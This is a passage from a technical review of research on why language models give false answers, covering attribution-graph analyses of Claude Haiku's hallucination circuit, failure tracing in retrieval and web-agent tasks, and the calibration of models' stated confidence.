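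Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for the first token of the apology. In it, features related to sport promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology and outweighs them. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, which suggests that they are on by default. The pieces of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names also activate "unknown name" features, which feed into the "can't answer" features. The model seems to treat names, too, as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

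When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball", and its "can't answer" features are weak or inactive because features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit them. This is consistent with the known-name and unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. The Haiku result adds that the "can't answer" features are active by default and that familiar names suppress them.

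### The wrong paper for Andrej Karpathy

The same circuit may explain a real hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper.

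In the Batson run, the "can't answer" features were active, two features for unknown names helped activate them, and none of the "known answer" features were active. In the Karpathy run, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. On this account, Haiku answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it could not readily recall the title of one of his papers.

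The researchers tested the circuit by changing the features in the original model:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | Haiku sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Haiku still doesn't abstain |
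| Batson | Strengthen "known answer" features | Haiku makes up an answer, and stronger changes have more effect |
| Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" features | Haiku eventually abstains |

The Karpathy result nearly meets the standard for explaining a single error, because it identifies a change that makes Haiku abstain instead of giving a false answer. The Batson result shows the reverse change, from an abstention to a false answer. Together they are good evidence that these features can influence whether Haiku answers.

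It is less clear that these features determined the response in the original run. Strengthening the "unknown name" features failed to make Haiku abstain about Jordan. His "known answer" features may still have outweighed them, or the identified circuit may be incomplete. The interventions that did work had to be "quite high" compared with the features' original activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism.

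As with other kinds of steering, strong interventions can produce unnatural activations. Setting a feature to zero would show what happens without it, but Ameisen and colleagues report that they must often set it to a negative multiple of its original value to change the output. Transcoder features are never negative without intervention. Strong suppression might also make Haiku decline to answer about a researcher whose papers it can name correctly. If so, the features explain why Haiku answers questions about familiar researchers in general, but not why this answer was false rather than true.

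The study also treats the error as a case of Haiku not knowing the answer. But Karpathy has written widely cited papers, and Haiku may have stored the title of one but failed to recall it. Asking for his papers in several other ways, as Calderon and colleagues did with facts from Wikipedia, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Why that paper?

The circuit helps explain why Haiku gave a title at all. Lindsey and colleagues explain the choice of title only as a reasonable guess, because Karpathy is known for his work on deep learning and the ImageNet paper is one of the best known in the field. This is plausible, but the same explanation would fit many other famous papers equally well.

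Attribution graphs can in principle explain why a model chose a particular answer. When Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph shows a path from "plays" and "sport" that favours several sports, which explains why the model named a sport. Another path, from Jordan's name, explains the choice of basketball because it favours basketball and works against football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the output.

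A similar analysis of the false title might show that it was more than a guess. Karpathy did co-author a paper called "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge", so Haiku may have begun to recall a real title and then continued with a more famous one that starts with the same word. Each graph explains only one token, so testing this would take at least two graphs, one for the start of "ImageNet" and another for the word after it. If features for Karpathy's own work contributed to "ImageNet" but features for the famous paper dominated at the next word, the model's recall would have failed partway through the answer.

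### Inactive features

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate covers many kinds of prompts, so the rate for false answers could be higher or lower. The Karpathy case illustrates several reasons why graphs fail.

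The most serious limitation is that a graph normally includes only active features. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature turns on when its total input exceeds 2 (the numbers are invented). In the Batson run, it receives +3 from features for the chat format and +1 from "unknown name" features, so its input is 4 and it turns on. In the Karpathy run, it receives +3 from the chat format and −2.5 from "known answer" features, so its input is 0.5 and it stays off. To explain the Karpathy answer, we need to know why the feature stayed off, but the graph omits inactive features, so it shows neither the feature nor the −2.5 that kept it off.

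Ameisen and colleagues give hallucination as an example of this problem. They can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters. They identified the relevant features for hallucination by comparing questions about known and unknown names and looking for features that were active in at least one question in each pair. This works well when a suitable comparison is available, but it gives up the method's main advantage, that the researcher does not need to know what to look for. For errors without an obvious comparison, they suggest searching for inactive features that would turn on if a single other feature were removed.

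### Frozen attention, error nodes and long chains

Because the method freezes attention, a graph can show that information moved from "Karpathy" to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended to his name or how strongly they would have done so under other conditions. If Haiku failed to recall a real paper because its fact-extracting heads attended too little to "Karpathy", as such heads in Gemma do with unknown names, the graph would not show this. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed during their interventions, so the interventions miss the same effects.

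The gap can make a graph useless even for a correct answer. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose the correct option, B. The graph showed only that features on the correct option had led to "B", not how Haiku had identified that option.

Error nodes hide other parts of the computation. They influence later features but have no inputs, so tracing stops at them. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's best transcoder. These are averages, and the error is much higher on some prompts. In one request for malware, written with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so tracing could not show which part of the request had led Haiku to refuse.

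Ameisen and colleagues say that their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept a model might represent. Rare facts are presumably among the most likely to be missing, so false answers about them may be especially hard to trace. If a graph of the Karpathy answer contained no feature for any of his real papers, that would be weak evidence that Haiku had not stored any of them.

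A graph becomes less reliable as the chain of influences gets longer. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the 18-layer model and to its replacement, then compared how later layers responded. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the change, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

In another test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs. They apparently used the 18-layer model for this test, as in their other evaluations of graphs. The result suggests that graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, but part of the agreement follows automatically from how the interventions work.

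The explanation of the Karpathy answer is a chain of this kind, from his name to the "known answer" features, then to the "can't answer" features, and finally to the first word of the reply. The 18-layer results don't show how reliable such a chain is in Haiku, whose transcoder is less accurate. The best evidence for this chain is therefore the intervention that made Haiku itself abstain, even though the intervention had to be strong.

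### Tracing attention

Anthropic researchers have since filled part of the attention gap. The score that decides how strongly a head attends from one position to another is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each residual stream as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the formula then shows how much each pair of features, one from each position, adds to the score. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

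When they returned to the question about the war, they found "correct answer" features on the option "1945", which caused the heads that carried "B" to the output to attend to that option. Steering these features changed Haiku's choice. But error nodes hid most of the inputs to the features, so the method showed how Haiku selected the option it had marked as correct, but only partly how it had marked that option.

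Another of their cases is more relevant to false answers. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads respond when the colour and object match, and others respond when they clash. Replacing the yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to work out "yellow" first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of that. If models use different mechanisms to produce answers and to check them, Haiku could credit a paper to Karpathy and still answer "No" when asked whether he wrote it.

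This extension uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influences through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and a graph may be valid only for the exact prompt analyzed. Researchers must still search by hand for features that inhibit attention, and the case studies do not include a hallucination.

### Open models and automatic labels

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In a joint review on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and collaborators from several organisations say that these replications have reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs are generally sensible, but they often contain too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important steps. One open problem listed in the review is that graphs explain why a model behaved one way but not why it didn't behave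 another, which is the difficulty with the missing "can't answer" signal.

The review also lists as a limitation that each graph describes one run of a model rather than a general algorithm. This is an advantage over the averaged circuits from most earlier studies when the goal is to explain a single false answer.

The main practical obstacle is training the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, a powerful AI chip. DeepSeek-V3, which made up the three birthdays for Kalai, is far larger.

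Interpreting a graph is also slow, since labelling and grouping the features can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to do this for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They compared its groups with human ones on 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 81–83% of the time for automatic groups roughly the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. A second test, which used texts that activate the features, showed almost no difference between the automatic and human groups.

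The automatic method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Strengthening that group made the right answer more probable, including on questions that Gemma had originally got wrong. This suggests that graphs could help find where recall fails in a two-step question. But the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for, and the search is harder when nobody knows what went wrong. On arithmetic questions, the automatic labels were too coarse to show how the model reached its answer.

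Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested labels more directly by using them to change a model's answers. They used fixed rules to group features by their responses to a few related prompts, then suppressed the groups for one fact and strengthened those for another. If the labels are right, the model should then answer a question about one US state with the capital of the other.

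| Type of fact | Answers changed as intended | With random features |
|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The researchers tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair and counted the best result, which somewhat inflates the success rates, but the random features also had repeated attempts. In a smaller test with Austin as the intended answer, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and human-made groups for 38. The automatic labels are therefore about as useful as human ones for state capitals, but much less useful for painters.

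Faster labelling makes it practical to study many errors instead of a few, but both methods only organise the features already in a graph. A graph of the Karpathy answer would still leave out the inactive "can't answer" features, no matter how well a language model labelled the rest.

### Can several circuits explain the same answer?

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as a sequence of simple logical steps in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible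 with one another.

The number of explanations rose steeply with layer size. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so these results don't show how severe the problem is for them.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem in language models too. A large model has so many possible circuits that some with few connections in common will produce nearly identical outputs. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small differences between these outputs will not change the answer. The paper proves that such circuits exist but does not show how often researchers will encounter them.

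*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found alternatives in experiments on a common type of false answer. When small models have to name the capital of Hamlet's country, they sometimes stop at the intermediate step and answer "Denmark". Yavuz produced this kind of error in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each two-step question that a model answered correctly, he selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the right one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

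He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the error. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had originally preferred the right answer by a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was large. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, answers that a model gives with little confidence, which include many false ones, may be more likely to have several explanations.

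Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using sets of common and rare words. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough to achieve at least 99% of their performance. The differences seem to come mainly from the search procedure, which has to choose between interchangeable connections. The study examined whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so its results don't show whether the same is true of circuits made of features.

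Attribution graphs avoid one source of this ambiguity, because researchers calculate the influences directly instead of searching for a subset of connections that works. But the result still depends on the transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues made one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and another with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph had Copenhagen features in only one layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds its representation of Copenhagen over several layers, the longer graph is more accurate.

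Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each correctly predicts how to change the behaviour. A developer who only wants Haiku to abstain more often about people like Karpathy could use any circuit that achieves this. The claim that Haiku answered because it recognised his name needs more evidence. Other features might also have been suppressing the "can't answer" signal, in which case Haiku could have answered even without the "known answer" features. To test this, a researcher would have to set the "known answer" features to zero, rather than to negative values, and see whether Haiku then abstained.

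## Explaining failures in realistic tasks

Most of the experiments so far used one-line prompts with answers of a word or two. In ordinary use, people also ask models to follow detailed instructions, write code, answer questions from documents and operate websites. The input can be thousands of tokens long, and the output can go wrong at many points. Three studies from 2026 applied interpretability methods to errors in tasks like these, using open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

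### The wrong token and the right one

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, reduce each failed answer to a choice between the first wrong token and one that would have led toward a correct answer. For example, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without using commas. It began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have been fine.

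The quantity to explain is the gap between the two tokens' scores:

Δℓ = score(wrong token) − score(right token)

A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation divides this gap among the input tokens and hidden states. The relevance of a hidden state h is approximately

R(h) = Σₖ hₖ × ∂Δℓ/∂hₖ

where the sum runs over the numbers in h, and the gradients follow slightly modified rules. Positive relevance favours the wrong token and negative relevance favours the right one. In the itinerary example, the word "commas" in the instruction should have had clearly negative relevance. It did in the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, but not in the small one.

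If the input tokens reveal nothing, Tan and colleagues build an attribution graph. Its nodes are whole hidden states, so the method needs no transcoder, but the nodes have no readable labels.

To choose failures, they had four language models propose the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals. The right token had to restore a correct answer when substituted. The wrong token also had to lead by more than 1 in score, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable. Most failures did not qualify:

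| Task | Average input | Failures | Suitable for analysis | Explained in first round of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 54 tokens | 265 | 21% | 18 of 21 |
| Programming | 169 tokens | 270 | 20% | 12 of 19 |
| Mathematics | 116 tokens | 91 | 41% | 5 of 16 |
| Multi-step assistant tasks | 12,374 tokens | 300 | 17% | most |

For the three tasks with exact counts, this suggests that the method explained roughly 12–18% of all failures. That estimate is uncertain because two annotators initially agreed on the classification of only 47–71% of the cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on programming rose to 88%. Failures in the instruction and assistant tasks were most often excluded because no single token would have corrected the answer, so the remaining cases are probably the easier ones.

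"Explained" means that the annotators could see a pattern in the relevance scores. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token, a description that fits almost any ignored instruction. To test the scores, the researchers masked the input tokens that most favoured the wrong choice. This changed the model's preferred token in all 60 failures tested, after an average of 1.7 masked tokens, so the wrong choices did depend on those tokens. But masking can only reveal tokens with too much influence. To show that the model wrote a comma because it gave too little weight to "commas", someone would have to strengthen that word's influence and see whether the comma disappears.

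The method did worst on mathematics. In one case, the model had written 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.4 and then continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. Relevance scores for whole hidden states can't show how the model calculated the power.

In another mathematics case, the graph traced the model's preference for the wrong token mostly to internal biases, especially the token that marks the start of the text. The reasoning the model had already written contributed very little. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model had a built-in predisposition towards the wrong token, rather than that it misread its reasoning.

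The start-of-text token is the same in every prompt, so it contains no information about the problem. Attention heads often attend heavily to it regardless of the content. The graph therefore suggests that the model fell back on a default, but it doesn't show why the reasoning failed to override it. The reasoning's low relevance may also be misleading, because the scores add up positive and negative contributions that can cancel out. A simple check would be to change the reasoning and see whether the model still prefers the same wrong token.

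### Wrong answers from the right documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A model can still give a wrong answer when the documents contain the right one. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in Llama 3 8B, using questions that require facts from several passages.

The study collected 500 right and 500 wrong answers for each of three datasets. It used transcoders to make attribution graphs, then merged the features at each token. The graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, while those for wrong answers were shallower and more fragmented, with influence concentrated on a few tokens. The graphs for Qwen3 8B showed the same differences.

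Guo and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from a graph whether the answer was wrong. On average, it was 11.5% more accurate than Llama's yes-or-no judgment of its own answer. They describe this as detecting answers unfaithful to the documents, but the labels came from another language model that judged only whether answers were correct. A wrong answer that faithfully repeated a misleading passage could therefore be counted as unfaithful.

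A graph's shape can predict an error without explaining it. Right and wrong answers came from different questions, as in many studies of error probes, so a fragmented graph may only indicate a hard question. In this first experiment, the search may also have missed the necessary passage, leaving the model with nothing to connect. Shape alone doesn't identify which passage the model misused or what would have corrected the answer.

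A second experiment comes closer to an explanation. Guo and colleagues used 667 questions whose documents included both useful and distracting passages. When Llama answered incorrectly, its graphs showed less influence among the words of the question and more influence from the question on answer words that matched the documents. The researchers suggest that the model relied on matching text before it had properly processed the question.

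To test this, they changed the attention weights as the model ran. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In the higher layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the generated text. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions, or 12% of the roughly 290 that Llama had got wrong.

One question was whom the singer of "May We All" plays in the film *Country Strong*. Llama first answered "Tim McGraw", the singer's name. After the researchers changed its attention, it gave the character's name, James Canter. The answer therefore depended on how the model distributed its attention. But the researchers made all three changes at once, so we don't know which one mattered, and they didn't test arbitrary changes of the same size as a control.

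The same remedy may not work for other kinds of documents. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied errors about tables and graphs supplied in the prompt. It found these errors were consistently associated with the feed-forward layers, while the role of attention varied more between tasks.

### Acting on web page elements that don't exist

An agent is a model that works towards a goal by taking actions and reading the results. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of available actions and had to choose one. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop".

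This error is unusually clear because a program can check whether the action is on the list. Of 2,071 actions in 300 tasks, 32.6% were not on it. Many of the invented elements, such as "Search" or "Find", fit the agent's plan but were not on the page.

A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the agent had written anything. Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent was already committed to the invented action. The probe may instead have detected pages where the obvious action was unavailable, which would make an error likely even if the agent had not yet committed to one.

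Steering had a much larger effect. Adding a direction from a probe at the point where the agent starts to identify the page element corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 invented actions, so the success rate is imprecise. When the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON format, the same direction corrected only 58%. Its effect seems to depend partly on how the list is laid out.

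Attempts to locate the cause in particular components were much less successful. The best of more than 40 combinations of attention heads and MLP layers corrected 8.9% of the errors. Disrupting single components could make the agent produce invalid actions, but these tended to be gibberish such as "VA R-1000000000", unlike the plausible "Search make, model, or keyword" that it invented without disruption. Because the errors were different, these disruptions provide little evidence about what caused the original ones.

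The researchers also used patching to find which part of the prompt mattered when the agent wrote "Search". Adding noise to the action list roughly halved the probability of that word, while adding noise to the task description hardly changed it. Restoring the hidden state at the last layer brought the probability back. Restoring it at that depth almost has to have this effect, so the only useful result is that the list mattered. It remains unclear which of its entries made a search box seem available.

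Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the tools can detect and steer the agent's decision but cannot explain it. They don't report what share of failures the tools explain, and the 85% is not that share. The steering direction may simply make the agent more likely to copy from the list, which would correct an invented action whatever had caused it.

### Finding where an error begins

The researcher knows which token to explain in a one-word answer, but in a longer answer the first visibly wrong statement may follow from an earlier choice. Tan and colleagues used language models to find the first wrong token. At least two models picked exactly the same token in only 56–74% of cases, although two picked tokens within three of each other in 87–89%. An attribution graph explains a single token, so a researcher who is off by three tokens can end up explaining the wrong decision.

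Failures are harder to explain in agents, because a run can last hundreds of steps. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs. The annotators agreed fairly well on its location, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were much worse at locating it. The best found the first mistake in 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first mistake fell by 11–22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs.

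Much of this difficulty comes from the time and computation required. People can find most first mistakes if they have time to read the run, and Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that finds them better than the six large models do. Tracing also takes a lot of computation. A token can influence only itself and later tokens, so a 54-token prompt has about 1,500 possible connections between two layers, while a 12,374-token prompt has about 77 million. Faster computers and better pruning would help with both tasks.

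Some failed runs contain no single decisive mistake. When there are mistakes to trace, the step that counts as the start of the error depends on the definition. Rahman and colleagues mark the earliest wrong step, even if the agent later recovers from it. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end, and its best method found the exact step in only 24% of 1,140 failed runs. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5, repairs it, and makes a fatal one at step 40, the first definition selects step 5 and the second selects step 40. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition before they start tracing.

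### How early mistakes affect later text

Once a model has written something false, that statement becomes part of its input. Tracing a later error may correctly lead back to that statement, but this doesn't explain why the model made the first error.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested how much the first false statement in an answer contributes to later errors. They took 111 wrong answers from three models, and in each answer a false fact was followed by claims that built on it. When they replaced the false fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

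Inserting a different false fact worked about as well, and when asked separately, the models knew the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. Without this second replacement, a researcher would probably have wrongly concluded that the models knew the truth but had committed themselves to a falsehood. The original falsehood may instead have led to particular elaborations that the new one did not support. Commitment may still matter for facts a model knows, since earlier research found models defending a wrong answer with claims that they rejected when asked separately.

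Errors are more likely after earlier errors. Chakrabarti (2026) found in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that a claim in a long answer was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. The increase ranged from 8% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 71% in one with 8 billion parameters. In the agent runs of Rahman and colleagues, a step was 11–14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Difficult topics and tasks could explain part of both patterns, although Chakrabarti still found the effect in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

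It is less clear whether earlier mistakes do more damage than later ones. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduced faults into a model's computation and found that the model was less likely to recover from early ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) changed numbers in written solutions to mathematics problems. A wrong number in the last of four steps reduced accuracy by 52%, compared with 15% for one in the second step. Both results may be right, because a fault early in the computation can change the whole approach, while a wrong number in the last step leaves little text in which to correct it.

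The main difficulty in measuring the effect of early mistakes is the computation required. The earlier text is visible, so researchers can edit it, run the model again and see what changes. They need enough runs, and controls like the second false fact, to tell whether the truth of the edited text caused the change.

### Random choices and missing comparisons

Tan et al. and Guo et al. used greedy decoding. When a model samples instead, a long answer can be likely to contain a mistake even if a mistake is unlikely at any given point. Suppose an answer has 200 points at which the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The answer was therefore likely to contain a mistake, even though the model had a 99% chance of avoiding one at the point where it occurred.

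Here too, the hidden states can explain the 1% probability but not the random draw that produced the answer. A larger or better attribution graph could not explain the draw, even in principle. A researcher who saves the random seed can reproduce the answer but still can't explain why it was drawn.

Finally, it is hard to find a comparison in which the model succeeds. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create one by starting with a valid action and removing it from the list, but this made the agent invent an action in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the two runs chose the same action 28% of the time and were often on quite different pages, so their hidden states were no longer comparable.

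More resources would solve part of this problem. Researchers could use saved copies of websites to repeat a step under controlled conditions, and the later steps wouldn't need to match if they only wanted to explain that step. The successful 38% could also provide useful pairs if the researchers replaced the removed action with filler of the same length to keep the tokens aligned. But patching between those pairs would explain errors that the researchers had introduced, which may have different causes from the agent's own errors.

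Tan and colleagues avoid needing a second prompt by comparing two tokens after the same text. This works only if changing a single token would correct the answer. When an agent has misunderstood the whole task, there may be no such token, and any prompt on which it succeeds may differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. More computing power allows a wider search for a closely matching prompt but can't guarantee that one exists.

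## How accurate a model's stated confidence is

Few users can run a probe or trace a circuit, but anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is. Its stated confidence is useful if it matches how often the model is right, regardless of how the model produces it. Researchers can test this from behaviour alone by collecting many answers with a stated confidence for each, marking them right or wrong, and measuring calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) and discrimination (whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones).

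### Four measures on one question

Asking the model is only one way to measure its uncertainty from outside. Suppose a researcher asks a model where Oasis played its first gig and samples ten answers. The right answer is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| The Boardwalk | 3 |
| The Boardwalk, Manchester | 2 |
| Manchester's Boardwalk club | 2 |
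| The Haçienda | 2 |
| King Tut's Wah Wah Hut | 1 |

The first measure is token probability. With greedy decoding, the model answers "The Boardwalk", and the probability of that answer is the product of its token probabilities: 0.70 for "The", 0.71 for "Board", 1.00 for "walk", and 0.60 for stopping there instead of adding "Manchester". The result, about 0.30, is misleadingly low because the model names the Boardwalk seven times out of ten but splits that probability among three wordings. Using only the first token doesn't help, because "The Haçienda" also starts with "The".

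The second measure is agreement across repeated answers. Three of the ten answers match "The Boardwalk" exactly, but seven, including those three, mean the same thing, so agreement in meaning is 70%.

Semantic entropy extends this idea to the whole set of answers. The researcher groups the answers by meaning, usually with a second language model that judges whether two answers imply each other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

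semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all differed. Without grouping by meaning, the entropy of the five wordings would be 1.56, and the model would look much less certain than it is. Semantic entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. If the three remaining answers all named the Haçienda, agreement on the Boardwalk would still be 70%, but semantic entropy would fall to 0.61.

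The fourth measure is stated confidence. The researcher asks for a percentage, and the model might reply "95%".

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of commercial models often don't reveal token probabilities, and that sampling requires running the model many times. Asking the model to state its confidence avoids both problems. The other measures can also miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times with high probability, and its semantic entropy will be zero. Stated confidence could in principle do better, since the model's training data might include the fact that people often get this question wrong. But the stated percentage is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that it reflects the model's chance of being right.

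### What the 2022 study measured

Much of the optimism about models judging their own answers goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the larger models' probabilities for the options were well calibrated. The researchers also had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "True". The model judged its answers better when it first saw several of its own sampled answers.

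These confidences were token probabilities, not percentages the models wrote down, so the results don't show that stated confidence is accurate. The models were also mostly base models, and later training can damage calibration, as it did for GPT-4.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether their answer would be correct. This ability partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

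### Calibration of recent models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them released in 2025 or early 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that the answers could not end up in training data. A quarter of the questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are precise calculations, and a third group ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models had to give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and the prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess.

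The main measure was the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The study reports no AUROC, which would measure discrimination alone, but comparing each Brier score with that of a constant forecast partly separates the two. A model that is right 76% of the time and always states 76% would have perfect calibration, no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182. The last column below gives this constant-forecast score for each accuracy.

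| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

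The best models had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 7 to 9 percentage points. They clearly beat the constant forecast, so their stated confidence helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score because Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, but Claude's confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched the constant forecast, because its poor calibration offset any ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The confidence of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, was barely related to its accuracy, and was usually either about 25% or at least 80%.

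ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that two models did better than the human. The difference is 0.002, far less than the variation between runs, and the human was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Compared with a constant forecast, the volunteer's confidence was the most informative of all.

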